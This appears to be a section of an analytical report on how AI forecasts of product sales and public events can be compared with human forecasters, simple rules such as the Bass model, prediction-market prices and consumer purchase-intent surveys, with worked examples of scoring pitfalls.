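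The result is evidence about managers in general. It's weaker evidence about the people an AI would replace at an investment firm, because none of these people chose products or ventures for a living. The investors were closer to that role, but there were only three of them, and they were current students or recent graduates of an MBA program.

OpenAI vetted its professionals much more thoroughly for *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI on office work. Recruits needed at least four years in the occupation and a record of recognition and promotion, and they had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. On average, they had 14 years of experience. The vetting makes it much more likely that the recruits really do the job, but people with such strong résumés may be better at it than the typical professional, which would make the baseline harder to beat.

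Marketers with good résumés may not be good forecasters, because companies may promote them for running good campaigns, which is a different skill from predicting which product will sell. Still, experience can matter. Cambridge Judge Business School describes research on predicting chart hits in which students in their twenties, the music's target market, were poor judges of what would succeed. If researchers had compared an AI only with those students, it could have beaten them without being any better than the people who choose songs for a record label.

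## The case for comparing AI with market prices and simple rules

Every comparison group so far has consisted of people, so the baseline depends on whom the researchers recruited and when. Human scores also go out of date. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, points out that the AI systems on ForecastBench now answer different questions from those the superforecasters answered in 2024, and the new questions may be easier or harder.

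Another option is to compare AI with something that costs little or nothing and gives everyone the same answer, such as a base rate, a trend line, a counting rule or a market price. If a free forecast is just as accurate, there is little reason to pay for one from a person or an AI.

### Formulas against experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl made the classic case for simple rules in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of a statistical formula, on questions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend after parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. One likely reason is that a formula always gives the same answer from the same facts, while a person's answer can change with mood, fatigue or the last case they saw.

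Meehl allowed for exceptions. A formula might predict from a person's habits that they will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should overrule it. An AI that reads the news could have the same advantage over a fixed rule.

For a product already on sale, the simplest rule is that next month's sales will equal this month's. J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, long argued for testing forecasts against naive benchmarks of this kind. If a product sells 1,000 units in March and 1,040 in April, an AI that forecast 1,080 for April was off by less than 4%, but repeating the March figure would have been just as close.

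Armstrong also tested a more elaborate rule against people who knew about advertising. In *Predictive Validity of Evidence-Based Persuasion Principles*, Armstrong, Du and colleagues (2016) took 96 pairs of print ads and predicted which ad in each pair readers would remember better the next day. Seventeen novices rated how well each ad followed 195 principles, such as not mixing rational and emotional appeals. The researchers added up the ratings, using weights they had fixed in advance, and predicted that readers would better remember the ad with the higher total.

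This counting rule was right for 75% of the pairs. People with some expertise in advertising were right 55% of the time, and copy testing, which tries ads out on consumers, was right 57% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. An AI that scored 60% on these pairs would do better than the people with expertise but worse than novices using a checklist.

The rule's lead may be smaller than it looks. The 75% came from the raters' combined scores, so if the researchers scored the experts one at a time, part of the lead comes from averaging. Armstrong and a colleague had also checked the principles against ad pairs from the same series of books and dropped one principle afterward, so the material wasn't entirely new. The test also measured whether people remembered an ad, not whether they bought the product. The rule took work to develop, since its principles drew on 687 papers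 and books, but people with no background in advertising could then use it.

### The Bass model for new products

A new product has no past sales to extend into the future, so the usual formula is the Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969. *Diffusion of New Products* describes the pattern behind it as recurring across many products and countries.

The model assumes that some people buy a product regardless of what others do, while others buy it because people around them already have. It predicts sales in each period as follows:

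sales = (*p* + *q* × adopters so far / *m*) × (*m* − adopters so far)

Here *m* is the number of people who will ever buy the product, *p* is the strength of independent buying and *q* is the strength of imitation. The second bracket is the number of people who haven't bought yet, and the first is the share of them who buy in this period.

If *p* = 0.03, *q* = 0.38 and *m* = 1,000,000, sales in the first period are 0.03 × 1,000,000 = 30,000, because nobody has bought the product yet. In the second period, those 30,000 adopters make up 3% of the market, so the share of remaining people who buy rises to 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.03 = 0.0414. With 970,000 people left, sales are about 40,000. Sales peak at about 110,000 in the eighth period, then fall as fewer people are left to buy.

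Before launch, someone has to supply all three numbers. The values of *p* and *q* in the example are averages from *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990), which combined 213 applications of such models. A company can also borrow values from a similar older product. *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics* (Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran, 2013) describes how Bass and others forecast subscriptions to satellite television in the 1990s. They asked managers whether the pattern would look more like color television in the 1960s or cable television in the 1980s, and the managers chose cable.

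The size of the market, *m*, usually comes from surveys, population data or managers' judgment. If managers think that two million people will eventually buy the product instead of one million, every sales forecast doubles. By comparison, raising *q* from 0.38 to 0.5 increases the second-period forecast only from about 40,000 to 44,000, although the effect grows later. The rule may therefore depend mostly on one human estimate, even though it seems to work without human forecasters.

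Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran also tested how accurate such forecasts are. They took *p* and *q* from 23 older electronics products, such as VCRs and fax machines, and used them to forecast US sales of 21 newer ones, including DVD players, digital cameras and smartphones. They divided each error by the product's average yearly sales, because dividing by that year's sales would have exaggerated misses in the early years, when sales are tiny (a forecast of 10,000 when 1,000 sell is off by 900%). The errors were still large with all four methods they tried.

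The published averages did worse than values the researchers estimated from the older products. Averaging several older products was more accurate than relying on the most similar one, but using more than five or six added little. Earlier tests were much smaller, and the satellite television forecast could be checked against only five data points. Estimates can also be unreliable after a product has gone on sale. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* examined 12 innovations and found that the estimates are biased and keep shifting as later sales come in. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026) reviews more elaborate versions of the model that add factors such as price, but each added factor requires estimating another number before launch.

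When errors are this large, an AI could easily beat the Bass model and still be no use for deciding how many units to make. But a company's own forecasts may be no better than a simple curve. Kellogg Insight's *How to Predict Demand for Your New Product* (2017) describes a study of 133 Dell products. For most of them, a triangle best described sales over time, with a climb to a peak and then a decline. The researchers forecast each product's sales with a curve taken from similar products, and the average error was about 9% smaller than in Dell's original forecasts.

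The Dell method also used information a company would already have, such as its estimate of total demand, so it improved on the planners' judgment without replacing it. *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series*, a review by Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014), recommends a similar mix. It recommends formal models as the core of forecasts for new durable products, but says that no single method is likely to be accurate on its own. For new products, then, an AI should probably be compared with a simple curve combined with the company's own estimate of market size, and the AI should get that estimate too.

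### What copying a market price is worth

Prediction markets often provide a much better free forecast of public events. People trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents implies a probability of about 36%. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can try to profit by trading, which moves the price.

ForecastBench takes half of its questions from prediction platforms. On its main leaderboard, it gives forecasters the price from ten days before their forecasts are due. (Metaculus has no trading, so its "price" is the crowd's combined forecast.) An AI can therefore do well by repeating the price. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. It gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions.

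In *The Copier Line*, a forum post from August, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get on ForecastBench by copying the market price every time. Bastani and colleagues, who run the benchmark, confirm that they measure the difficulty of a market question by the market's own Brier score. A forecaster's adjusted score is their Brier score minus the market's, so someone who submits the price from the day forecasts are due gets exactly zero.

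ForecastBench then adds back the market's average Brier score, about 0.077, and converts the result to an index. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines the index as (1 − √Brier score) × 100, so a perfect score is 100. Copying the market price from the due date scores (1 − √0.077) × 100, or about 72.3. Copying the older price that ForecastBench supplies scores lower, about 70.9, because prices get more accurate in the ten days between the two dates.

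| Forecaster, on market questions in August 2026 | Index |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50.0 |
| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 |
| Baseline models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price supplied | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

The institute runs the baseline models itself, without news or other tools. Without the market price, they did barely better than always answering 50%. Having the price raised their score by about 16 points, but they would have scored higher still by submitting it unchanged. Someone who saw only the 68.1 score could mistake it for forecasting skill. The 51.5 score is little evidence of how well systems like Cassi's, which search for current information, can forecast.

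Dominus also compared each of 527 entries with the market price. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Before the correction, the superforecaster median and Cassi's system appeared to beat the price, but luck alone could explain this. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the price, and even if none of them had a real advantage, about two would be expected to appear better.

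Dominus describes the 442 as scoring worse than "the price they were handed", which is slightly too harsh. The test used the price on the due date, so some of them may have matched or beaten the older price they saw. In a separate comparison with the older price, 204 of 273 leaderboard entries (75%) scored no better than copying that price would have.

About half of the questions also left little room to beat the market, because the price was within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If the price is 97% and the event happens, the market's Brier score is 0.0009, so even a perfect forecaster would score only 0.0009 better.

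Dominus argues that the correction shouldn't apply to the superforecasters and Cassi, because other people singled them out before the analysis. That is convincing for the superforecasters, who made their forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes, but less so for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* singled out Cassi's system because it already ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, and Dominus was presumably testing many of the same results.

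The superforecasters' advantage over the market is still uncertain. On the 57 market questions that have resolved, their Brier score was 0.083, about 17% better than the market's 0.100, but they made all of those forecasts on a single day. They had also seen the market price, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

### Adding information to the price

A forecaster can be less accurate than the market price and still be useful. Suppose two events both happen. The market gave them 60% and 90%, and an AI gave them 90% and 55%. The AI's Brier score is 0.106, worse than the market's 0.085. The average of the two forecasts scores 0.069, which is better than either, because the AI and the market made their larger errors on different events.

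*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, compared the system with a prediction market on 1,610 questions. The system was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining their forecasts was more accurate than using the market alone. A company that already has a market price should therefore test how much an AI improves on that price when the two are combined, rather than whether the AI is more accurate by itself.

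An AI that only copies the market price can't improve it. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) measured how much a forecaster's answers improve a statistical model's predictions when the model already has the price. Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench and about 371,000 forecasts, leading AI models added almost nothing, and newer models added no more than older ones. The improvement from AI models was roughly equivalent to raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 50% to 50.05%, compared with 50% to 55% for superforecasters.

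The human figure comes from 23 people and 56 questions in one round, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The authors, who build forecasting systems themselves, also found that systems with research tools seemed to add somewhat more than the plain models did, but they call this evidence fragile. The finding would fit the result in *AIA Forecaster*, and it suggests that finding new information matters more here than using a bigger model.

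### The Financial Times test on interest rates

US Federal Reserve decisions are well suited to comparing AI, people and market prices, because financial markets follow them closely and the outcome is soon known. In *Kalshi maintains a ‘perfect forecast record’ in predicting Fed rate decisions*, Angelo (2026) reports a study in which the prediction market Kalshi beat professional forecasters. On these questions, the market price may be harder for AI to beat than the professionals' forecasts.

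The Financial Times compared an AI system's forecasts of interest-rate decisions with those of both the market and superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes the test as a backtest, meaning that the AI forecast past decisions, starting with November 2024, with controls to stop it from using later information. The AI was about as accurate as the market but no better. Harford, a Financial Times columnist, sums up the evidence on interest rates the same way.

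The AI's written reasoning suggests that it scores about the same as the market price because it starts from that price and rarely moves far from it. For the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it listed prediction and futures markets as its starting points.

Superforecasters did better than both the market and the AI in forecasting the Fed's September 2025 rate cut, according to Good Judgment. Beforehand, they gave the cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90% for a time. The differences in Brier score are tiny. A forecast of 92% scored 0.0064 and one of 88% scored 0.0144, while the superforecasters scored zero. If the Fed had not cut rates, the superforecasters would have scored 1, the worst possible result.

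Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this comparison too, but an earlier Financial Times analysis also found superforecasters more accurate than futures markets. They were 30% more accurate on average on Fed decisions in 2024 and 2025, according to the analysis as quoted in Good Judgment's *Alternative data*.

Together, these results suggest that the same AI could be better than professional forecasters, level with the market and worse than superforecasters. But they come from different tests and different markets, so they don't form a single ranking. The Fed makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, so the Financial Times test, published in July 2026, can have covered only about 14. A tie over so few decisions doesn't establish that AI and the market are equally accurate.

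### Where there is no price, and what a price contains

Most business questions have no market price. For example, nobody is likely to run a public market on whether a small company's new shampoo will sell 10,000 units. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that prediction markets cover only "a small sample of general-interest questions". Even for central banks, coverage has gaps. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim* could compare only the 25 recent meetings of four central banks for which it had forecasts from both Good Judgment and Polymarket.

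The company could set up a prediction market among its own staff. The 2014 review by Goodwin and colleagues mentions successful uses of prediction markets for sales, but none that forecast a new product's sales period by period before launch. Such a market would require money and staff time. Its price would combine employees' judgments, so it would still be a human baseline, though probably a better one than a single manager's opinion.

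Public prices also come from people. They are free to look up only because traders have already done the research, so an AI that forecasts less accurately than a price may be losing to the combined work of thousands of people. Because the price is free, it is a good reference for deciding whether an AI forecast is worth buying. But most people would also forecast less accurately than the price, so comparing AI with it is a poor way to tell whether AI forecasts as well as a person.

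Using market prices doesn't solve the problem of references changing over time either. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on ForecastBench's market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, even though their forecasts hadn't changed. The whole scale had shifted because the market was less accurate on newly added questions. The adjusted score, which compares forecasters with the market on the questions they answered, stayed the same, so Dominus recommends quoting that score instead.

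Prices can also reflect AI judgment, since traders can use AI forecasts to decide what to buy. An AI that is less accurate than the market over a full set of questions could still help traders make money, because they can bet only where the price looks most wrong. Their trades push prices toward the AI's forecasts. The more traders do this, the harder the market becomes to beat, and an AI that only matches the market may partly be matching other AIs.

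## How well marketers, managers and analysts predict product sales

The argument for comparing AI with working forecasters depends on how often those forecasters are right. The few published measurements of their accuracy differ a lot, mostly because they cover different tasks. Experienced people have had some success separating promising inventions from hopeless ones, but have done badly at choosing between television ads and predicting how much a new product will sell.

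### What managers report about their own forecasts

In 2002, Kenneth Kahn, a specialist in new-product forecasting, asked marketing managers how accurate their sales forecasts had been one year after launch. They reported an average accuracy of 58%. *New Product Forecasting Benchmarks*, in the PDMA Handbook of New Product Development, gives the averages by product type.

| Type of new product | Average reported accuracy |
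|---|---|
| Cost improvement (the same product, made more cheaply) | 72% |
| Product improvement | 65% |
| Line extension (such as a new flavor) | 63% |
| Market extension (an existing product for new customers) | 54% |
| New category for the company | 47% |
| New to the world | 40% |

"Accuracy" in surveys like this usually means 100% minus the percentage error. If a product sold 10,000 units, a forecast of 5,800 or 14,200 was 58% accurate. The figure isn't the share of forecasts that came true, so it can't be meaningfully compared with the 50% a coin toss would get.

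A forecast's accuracy also depends on whether the error is divided by actual sales or by the forecast. Suppose a manager forecasts 10,000 sales and the product sells 6,000. The error of 4,000 is 67% of actual sales, for an accuracy of 33%, but 40% of the forecast, for an accuracy of 60%. Managers who divide by the forecast will therefore look more accurate whenever sales fall short of it.

Self-reports may overstate accuracy in other ways. SAS's *The perils of forecasting benchmarks* (2012) points out that people answering an unaudited survey may be guessing. A manager may remember successful launches best, or leave out a product that the company withdrew after six months. Kahn's samples were also small. Only 29 people gave a figure for cost improvements, and their answers varied so much that the 72% could easily be eight points too high or too low.

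The Institute of Business Forecasting's *New Product Forecasting Planning Benchmark Report* (2017), a later survey of 791 forecasters and demand planners, found a similar pattern. Respondents reported average errors of 35% for product improvements, 36% for market extensions and 64% for new products, or accuracies of 65%, 64% and 36%. The first accuracy figure matches Kahn's, and the last is close to Kahn's 40% for products new to the world. The two surveys are good evidence that unfamiliar products are harder to forecast, but weaker evidence for the exact percentages, since both relied on what people said about their own work.

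A comparison with ordinary retail forecasts suggests that the percentages don't all measure the same thing. Chaman Jain, of St. John's University, combined five years of IBF surveys and found that retailers' forecasts one month ahead were off by about 30% for a single item, 18% for a whole category and 9% for total sales. Kahn's managers reported an error of only 28% for cost improvements a year after launch. They may have been comparing totals, in which errors on individual items or months partly cancel out, because they probably weren't better at forecasting a year ahead than retailers are at forecasting a month ahead.

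Gilliland (2012), in *More on forecasting benchmarks*, doubts that anyone can combine companies' forecast errors into an industry average when the companies calculate them differently. For example, suppose a company forecasts 200 sales for a product that sells 100, and 10,500 for one that sells 10,000. One standard method averages the two percentage errors, 100% and 5%, which gives about 53%. Another adds up the units by which the forecasts were off, 600, and divides by total sales, 10,100, which gives about 6%.

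### Choosing the more effective advertisement

Recorded predictions don't rely on people remembering what they predicted. In *Marketers' Intuitions about the Sales Effectiveness of Advertisements* (2016), Hartnett, Kennedy and colleagues asked marketers from around the world to predict which television ads were more effective at producing sales. The marketers were right no more often than chance.

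*How's Your Judgement?* (Hartnett and Kennedy, 2017), a conference summary, covers about 700 people at a global consumer goods company and its agencies, who made up to five predictions each. Some were marketers, while others created ads or studied consumers. Of roughly 2,200 predictions, 51% were correct. A sample of that size would probably have revealed a true rate of 55%, but it is less informative than it looks because many people judged the same ads.

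People with experience in the relevant product category, and those working in marketing or consumer insights, got 5 to 10 more predictions right in every hundred than other participants, according to Hartnett and Kennedy. The overall average was 51%, so even these groups can't have been far above chance unless they were small. For example, if they made up half of the participants and led by eight points, they would have been right 55% of the time and everyone else 47%.

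Neither years in the job nor responsibility for approving ads made forecasts more accurate. Researchers who recruit senior staff to set a higher bar may therefore get no better forecasts than from juniors. Experience may not help much with products either. In *Predicting new product sales*, Kleinknecht and Van Der Panne (2019) studied 215 innovators and found that a firm's experience, including its experience with innovation, did not make sales two years after launch easier to predict.

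The main weakness of the Hartnett study here is that it tested advertisements, not products. Marketers who can't tell which ad will sell more shampoo might still know whether people want the shampoo. Professionals also made the ads, so the differences between them may have been harder to see than those between a good product idea and a hopeless one. Still, the result is consistent with the 55% that people with some advertising expertise scored in the study by Armstrong and colleagues, which measured whether readers remembered print ads.

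### Screening inventions

Forecasts by analysts at the Canadian Innovation Centre, in Waterloo, provide a better test of judgment about products. The centre told inventors whether an idea was worth pursuing, for a fee of about $185 in 1995. An analyst, typically an engineer, spent five to seven hours on each idea and rated it on 37 characteristics, such as expected profitability, development risk and whether a patent could protect it. The analyst then presented the idea to colleagues, and they agreed on a grade from A to E.

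In *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, Åstebro and Koehler (2007) checked these grades against whether inventors said in surveys that they had ever started to sell the invention. The table shows the share who said they had.

| Grade | Ideas, 1989–1993 | Reached market | Ideas, 1994–2001 | Reached market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: develop it | 28 | 71% | 2 | 0% |
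| B: may go forward, but collect more data | 38 | 24% | 36 | 17% |
| C: go forward, but expect modest returns | 82 | 20% | 38 | 21% |
| D: doubtful | 341 | 4% | 383 | 7% |
| E: stop | 70 | 1% | 6 | 0% |
| All | 559 | 11% | 465 | 9% |

Åstebro and Koehler count A, B and C as predictions of success and D and E as predictions of failure. By that measure, the analysts were right about 441 of the 559 earlier ideas, or 78.9%. But 499 of the ideas failed, so someone who predicted failure for every idea would have been right 89.3% of the time.

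Always predicting failure would be useless to anyone looking for a good invention, though. Of the 148 ideas that the analysts favored, 45 (30%) reached the market, nearly three times the rate for all ideas. If an investor gained $10 on each success and lost $1 on each failure, backing all 148 would earn $347, backing all 559 would earn $101, and backing none would earn nothing. The hit rate is a bad way to judge a search for rare successes because it counts missing a success as no worse than backing a failure.

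The hit rate also hides a large change in the later period, which becomes visible when the grades are turned back into counts.

| Measure | 1989–1993 | 1994–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' hit rate | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| Always predicting failure | 89.3% | 91.4% |
| Successes that the analysts favored | 45 of 60 | 14 of 40 |
| Pairs in the right order | 81% | 60% |

Each pair in the last row is one success and one failure, with ties counted as half, so random grades would score 50%. Only the overall hit rate supports Åstebro and Koehler's description of the later forecasts as still accurate. The analysts gave 83% of the later ideas a D, up from 61%, so they identified most of the failures but missed nearly two-thirds of the successes. Giving so many ideas the same grade also makes them harder to rank. The later grades were still informative, since 18% of the favored ideas reached the market,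 compared with 7% of the rest.

Starting to sell an invention is a low bar for success, but among inventions that got that far, those with better grades also tended to be more profitable. The median return was 26% for inventions graded A or B, −13% for those graded C and −29% for those graded D.

### Counting good and bad points

Åstebro and Elhedhli (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Simple Decision Heuristics*, tried to capture how experts combine the 37 ratings. Their rule counts an idea's good and bad points separately and forecasts success or failure from the two totals. It reproduced 91.8% of the experts' correct forecasts and predicted 86.0% of outcomes for later ideas not used to build it.

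The rule's 86.0% is higher than the experts' hit rates of about 80%, but may be lower than the accuracy of always predicting failure. Always predicting failure would have been right 89.3% and 91.4% of the time in the two periods above, and about 90% of the time for the ideas from 1993 alone, when 150 of 167 failed. If the ideas used to test the rule failed about as often, it would have been more accurate than the rule there too. The rule would still be useful if it identified some successes, since always predicting failure identifies none.

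An AI developer could make the same mistake on a much larger scale. If its system rejected every idea like these, the developer could advertise about 90% accuracy and a clear lead over the human experts. The developer should have to report how many successes the system identified and how many failures it predicted would succeed.

The rule also needs analysts to supply the ratings it counts, so it can replace their final judgment but not the hours of research before it. Other formulas did worse. Åstebro and Koehler fitted a statistical model to the earlier ideas, and its hit rate fell from 80.5% on those to 66.2% on the later ones. But they had set the model to catch roughly 75% of successes, so it predicted success more often than the analysts did in the later period, and its lower hit rate doesn't show that it was less useful.

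### Good rankings and bad probabilities

A company needs a probability to work out whether an investment is likely to pay off, and a grade doesn't provide one. Åstebro and Koehler argue that the analysts' judgments were badly calibrated because ideas succeeded less often than the judgments implied. The problem was somewhat worse for the 201 ideas with the most uncertain prospects. About 4% of these reached the market, compared with 15% of the others.

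They think the analysts concentrated on the details of each idea and neglected the base rate. The centre kept a large library of past reviews, but analysts used it to find a few similar ideas rather than to count how many had succeeded. The analysts also got little feedback, since the centre mostly learned about outcomes from newspaper articles.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for overconfidence is indirect because the analysts never stated probabilities. Åstebro and Koehler modeled how the ratings led to grades, and treated the model's probability of a favorable grade as the analysts' probability of success. However, an analyst who gave an idea a C may have thought it was worth a part-time effort and had a 20% chance of success, which would have been exactly right. Before seeing any data, the senior analyst expected fewer than 10% of ideas to succeed, close to the true 11%.

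As a remedy, Åstebro and Koehler suggest that a company use the past success rate of ideas with the same grade as its forecast. On the ideas from 1989–1993, this gives a Brier score of 0.071, about 26% lower than the 0.096 from forecasting the 11% base rate every time. But that test uses the same ideas to set the probabilities and to score them.

Applying the earlier success rates to the ideas from 1994–2001 gives a score of 0.080, and forecasting 11% for every idea gives 0.079. The advantage disappeared mainly because the analysts had changed how they graded. Ideas with a D were considerably more likely to succeed than before. So even experts who can rank ideas may give probabilities no better than the base rate unless someone keeps checking how often ideas with each grade succeed.

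### Analysts' forecasts of drug sales

The pharmaceutical industry has some of the best records for checking sales forecasts, because investment analysts publish estimates for individual drugs. FiercePharma's *Forget drug sales forecasts* reports that the consulting firm McKinsey compared 1,700 analyst forecasts with the actual sales of 260 drugs launched from 2002 to 2011.

More than 60% of analysts' consensus forecasts missed a drug's actual peak revenue by over 40%, according to a passage quoted in the forum post *Spread the wings of uncertainty, the research drug version*. Yet the median forecast was within 4% of the actual figure, and analysts were about as likely to guess too low as too high. But a company planning a factory for its only drug can't rely on errors balancing out across many drugs.

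The forecasts were off by 71% a year before launch and still off by 45% six years after it, according to *Commercial pharma forecasts are surprisingly inaccurate* (Tataru, 2020). Tataru works for IQVIA, which sells forecasting services, but the figures come from the McKinsey study.

Two consulting firms have done similar audits. Deloitte's *Key factors to improve drug launches* covers 149 drugs launched in the United States between 2012 and 2017, using the consensus forecast available when regulators approved each one. Deloitte's *Successful drug launch strategy* reports that only 16% came within 20% of expectations. L.E.K. Consulting's *Launch Monitor Lessons Learned* finds that 40% of products fell more than 20% short of consensus forecasts made just before launch.

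These errors are large considering how much the analysts knew. By the time of approval, the clinical trials are over and the number of patients with the disease is usually fairly well known. A consensus also combines several analysts' forecasts, so a typical individual analyst was probably less accurate.

One reader of the forum post objected that *Spread the wings of uncertainty, the research drug version* says little about industry experts, because the forecasts came from analysts at banks and brokers, who are not known for accuracy or lack of bias. The reader wanted to see drug companies' internal forecasts instead. This is a reasonable objection to using the audits to measure what drug companies know. An AI that beat these analysts would have beaten one group of working forecasters, but perhaps not the people who decide how much of a drug to make.

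A more basic problem is that none of these figures comes with a reference forecast, such as the average peak sales of earlier drugs for the same disease. The errors therefore show that sales are hard to predict, but not how skilled the analysts are.

### The products nobody launched

Almost all of this evidence leaves out the forecasts that mattered most, those that led a company to drop a product because a manager predicted it would fail, since nobody finds out whether the manager was right.

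Suppose a manager approves 20 of 100 proposed products, and 12 of the 20 succeed. Whether this 60% success rate reflects any skill depends on how many of the other 80 would have succeeded. If 60% of them would have, the manager could have done as well by picking at random. If only 5% would have, the manager is excellent at spotting winners. The company's sales records would be the same in both cases, because they cover only the 20 approved products.

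Launching only the products with high forecasts can also make unbiased forecasts look optimistic. Imagine 100 products that would each sell 10,000 units. A manager forecasts 14,000 for half of them and 6,000 for the rest, so the forecasts are right on average. The company launches only the 50 products with the higher forecast, and each sells 4,000 fewer units than forecast. An auditor concludes that the manager always overestimates, because the forecasts that were too low are never compared with sales.

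Real managers may also inflate their forecasts on purpose. Kahn's *Identifying the New Biases in New-Product Forecasting* describes managers who overestimate sales to get a product approved. Such a forecast is partly meant to persuade, so comparing AI with it would show little about how well the manager can predict.

The Canadian program partly avoids the selection problem because inventors could ignore its advice. Fifteen of the 411 earlier ideas graded D or E reached the market, so the researchers could count the analysts' misses. But a bad grade may have persuaded some inventors to abandon ideas that would have sold, which would make the grades look more accurate than they were. Åstebro and Koehler cite an analysis that found that this effect was small.

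The same data show that analysts look less skilled when researchers see only approved ideas. Across all the ideas from 1989–1993, the grades put 81% of the pairs in the right order. Among the 148 ideas graded A, B or C, they put only 70% of the pairs in the right order. The analysts' judgment was the same, but most of their correct decisions were rejections, which the second figure excludes.

Tests of AI on past launches include only products that reached the market. The researcher hides the sales figures and asks both the AI and some managers to predict them. But managers have already removed the ideas that looked hopeless to them, so the remaining products are the ones they find hardest to tell apart. They may score close to chance on these and still be useful to their employer because they screen out the hopeless ideas. The test doesn't show whether the AI can do that too, so a company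 that let it choose from the full list might launch some of them.

### What records would settle the question

The existing results suggest very different human baselines for different tasks. For choosing between television ads, the baseline is about 51% accuracy. For separating inventions that sell from those that don't, it is 81% of pairs correct in one period and 60% in another. For unit sales of a truly new product, the only broad figures are managers' own reports that their forecasts miss by about 60%.

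Better evidence would start with forecasts written for every proposal, including those later rejected, before anyone decides what to launch. Companies already produce many of these forecasts but seldom publish them. In Austria, however, companies applying to have a new medicine reimbursed must submit a sales forecast. *Assessing the Accuracy of Sales Forecasts Submitted by Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kossmeier, Themanns and colleagues, 2021) compares such forecasts for 102 drugs with at least three years of actual sales. These are companies' own forecasts, as the critic of the McKinsey study wanted, though a company may bias a forecast that it submits to those who will pay for the drug.

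A company can't learn from its records alone what rejected products would have sold. It would have to launch some of them, ideally chosen at random so that nobody's enthusiasm affects the result. This would be far too expensive for drugs or cars, but an online shop or a maker of phone apps could do it cheaply by running small trials of perhaps one in ten rejected ideas. If the company had recorded forecasts from its managers, an AI and a base rate for the same ideas, the trials would show which forecasts had been too low for products that sold well.

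## How well consumer panels and crowds predict product sales

Companies can also ask consumers about a new product instead of relying on marketers, who were close to chance at choosing between ads. The consumers usually say only whether they would buy the product themselves, and the company turns their answers into a sales forecast. The forecast can therefore be wrong because of their answers or because of how the company converts them.

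### From a product description to a forecast

In a concept test, a company shows people a description of a product that isn't on sale yet, often with a picture, and asks how likely they are to buy it. Their answer, usually on a five-point scale from "definitely will buy" to "definitely will not buy", is called their purchase intent. *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior* (Morwitz, 2012) cites a 1989 study in which 70% to 90% of market research firms' clients said they regularly used purchase intent measures.

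The table shows how a company might convert the answers for a new shampoo. All the figures are invented.

| Answer | Share of the panel | Share of these people who will buy | Buyers per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely will buy | 20% | 40% | 8 |
| Probably will buy | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| May or may not buy | 20% | 5% | 1 |
| Probably will not buy | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| Definitely will not buy | 10% | 0% | 0 |

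Sixty people in 100 say they will definitely or probably buy the shampoo, but the company expects only 13 to buy it. If there are a million households in the market, and half of them will hear about the shampoo and find it in a shop, the forecast is 65,000 buyers. Counting all 60 as buyers would give 300,000.

The forecast depends heavily on the conversion rates in the third column. If 60% rather than 40% of the "definitely" group bought the shampoo, the forecast would rise to 85,000. But even if the rates are wrong, a company that applies the same rates to five product ideas may still rank the ideas correctly.

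### Why companies adjust the answers

Sun and Morwitz (2010), in *Stated intentions and purchase behavior*, give three reasons why people don't buy what they said they would. People misreport their intentions, and often exaggerate their interest in new products, especially high-tech ones. Circumstances change after the survey, for example if someone's income falls or a shop cuts the price. Finally, people who still want the product may find it out of stock. These errors don't cancel out across a panel, so surveying more people won't remove them.

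In many studies, most purchases came from people who had said they had no plans to buy, according to *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services* (Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar, 2000). Such people seldom buy, but there are many of them. For example, if 90 people in 100 have no plans to buy and 10% of them buy anyway, they make nine purchases. The ten people who plan to buy make only five if half of them do so.

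To work out conversion rates, a company needs to know how a group of people answered and what they later bought. For an existing product it can use past surveys, but for a new one it has to borrow rates from similar products or use industry norms. The research firm Ipsos argues in *New Concepts Benefit From Wider Testing* that the discount should vary with the price, the type of product and the type of customer. In its own studies, answers about durable goods costing more than $200 followed a different pattern from answers about cheaper products.

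Kalwani and Silk (1982), in *On the Reliability and Predictive Validity of Purchase Intention Measures*, also found differences between types of product. Purchases rose in a straight line with stated intent for durable goods, but for branded packaged goods the relationship changed at a threshold. A formula for predicting purchases of durable goods from stated intent may therefore not work for packaged goods.

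Some researchers think people's answers about what they intend to buy need no adjustment. Green and Armstrong (2012), in *Demand Forecasting*, write that intentions data give unbiased forecasts of demand, citing a 2007 study. They also say that errors in people's answers are often large, especially for new products. Both could be true if overestimates for some products balance underestimates for others, but the forecast for a company launching a single product could still be far off.

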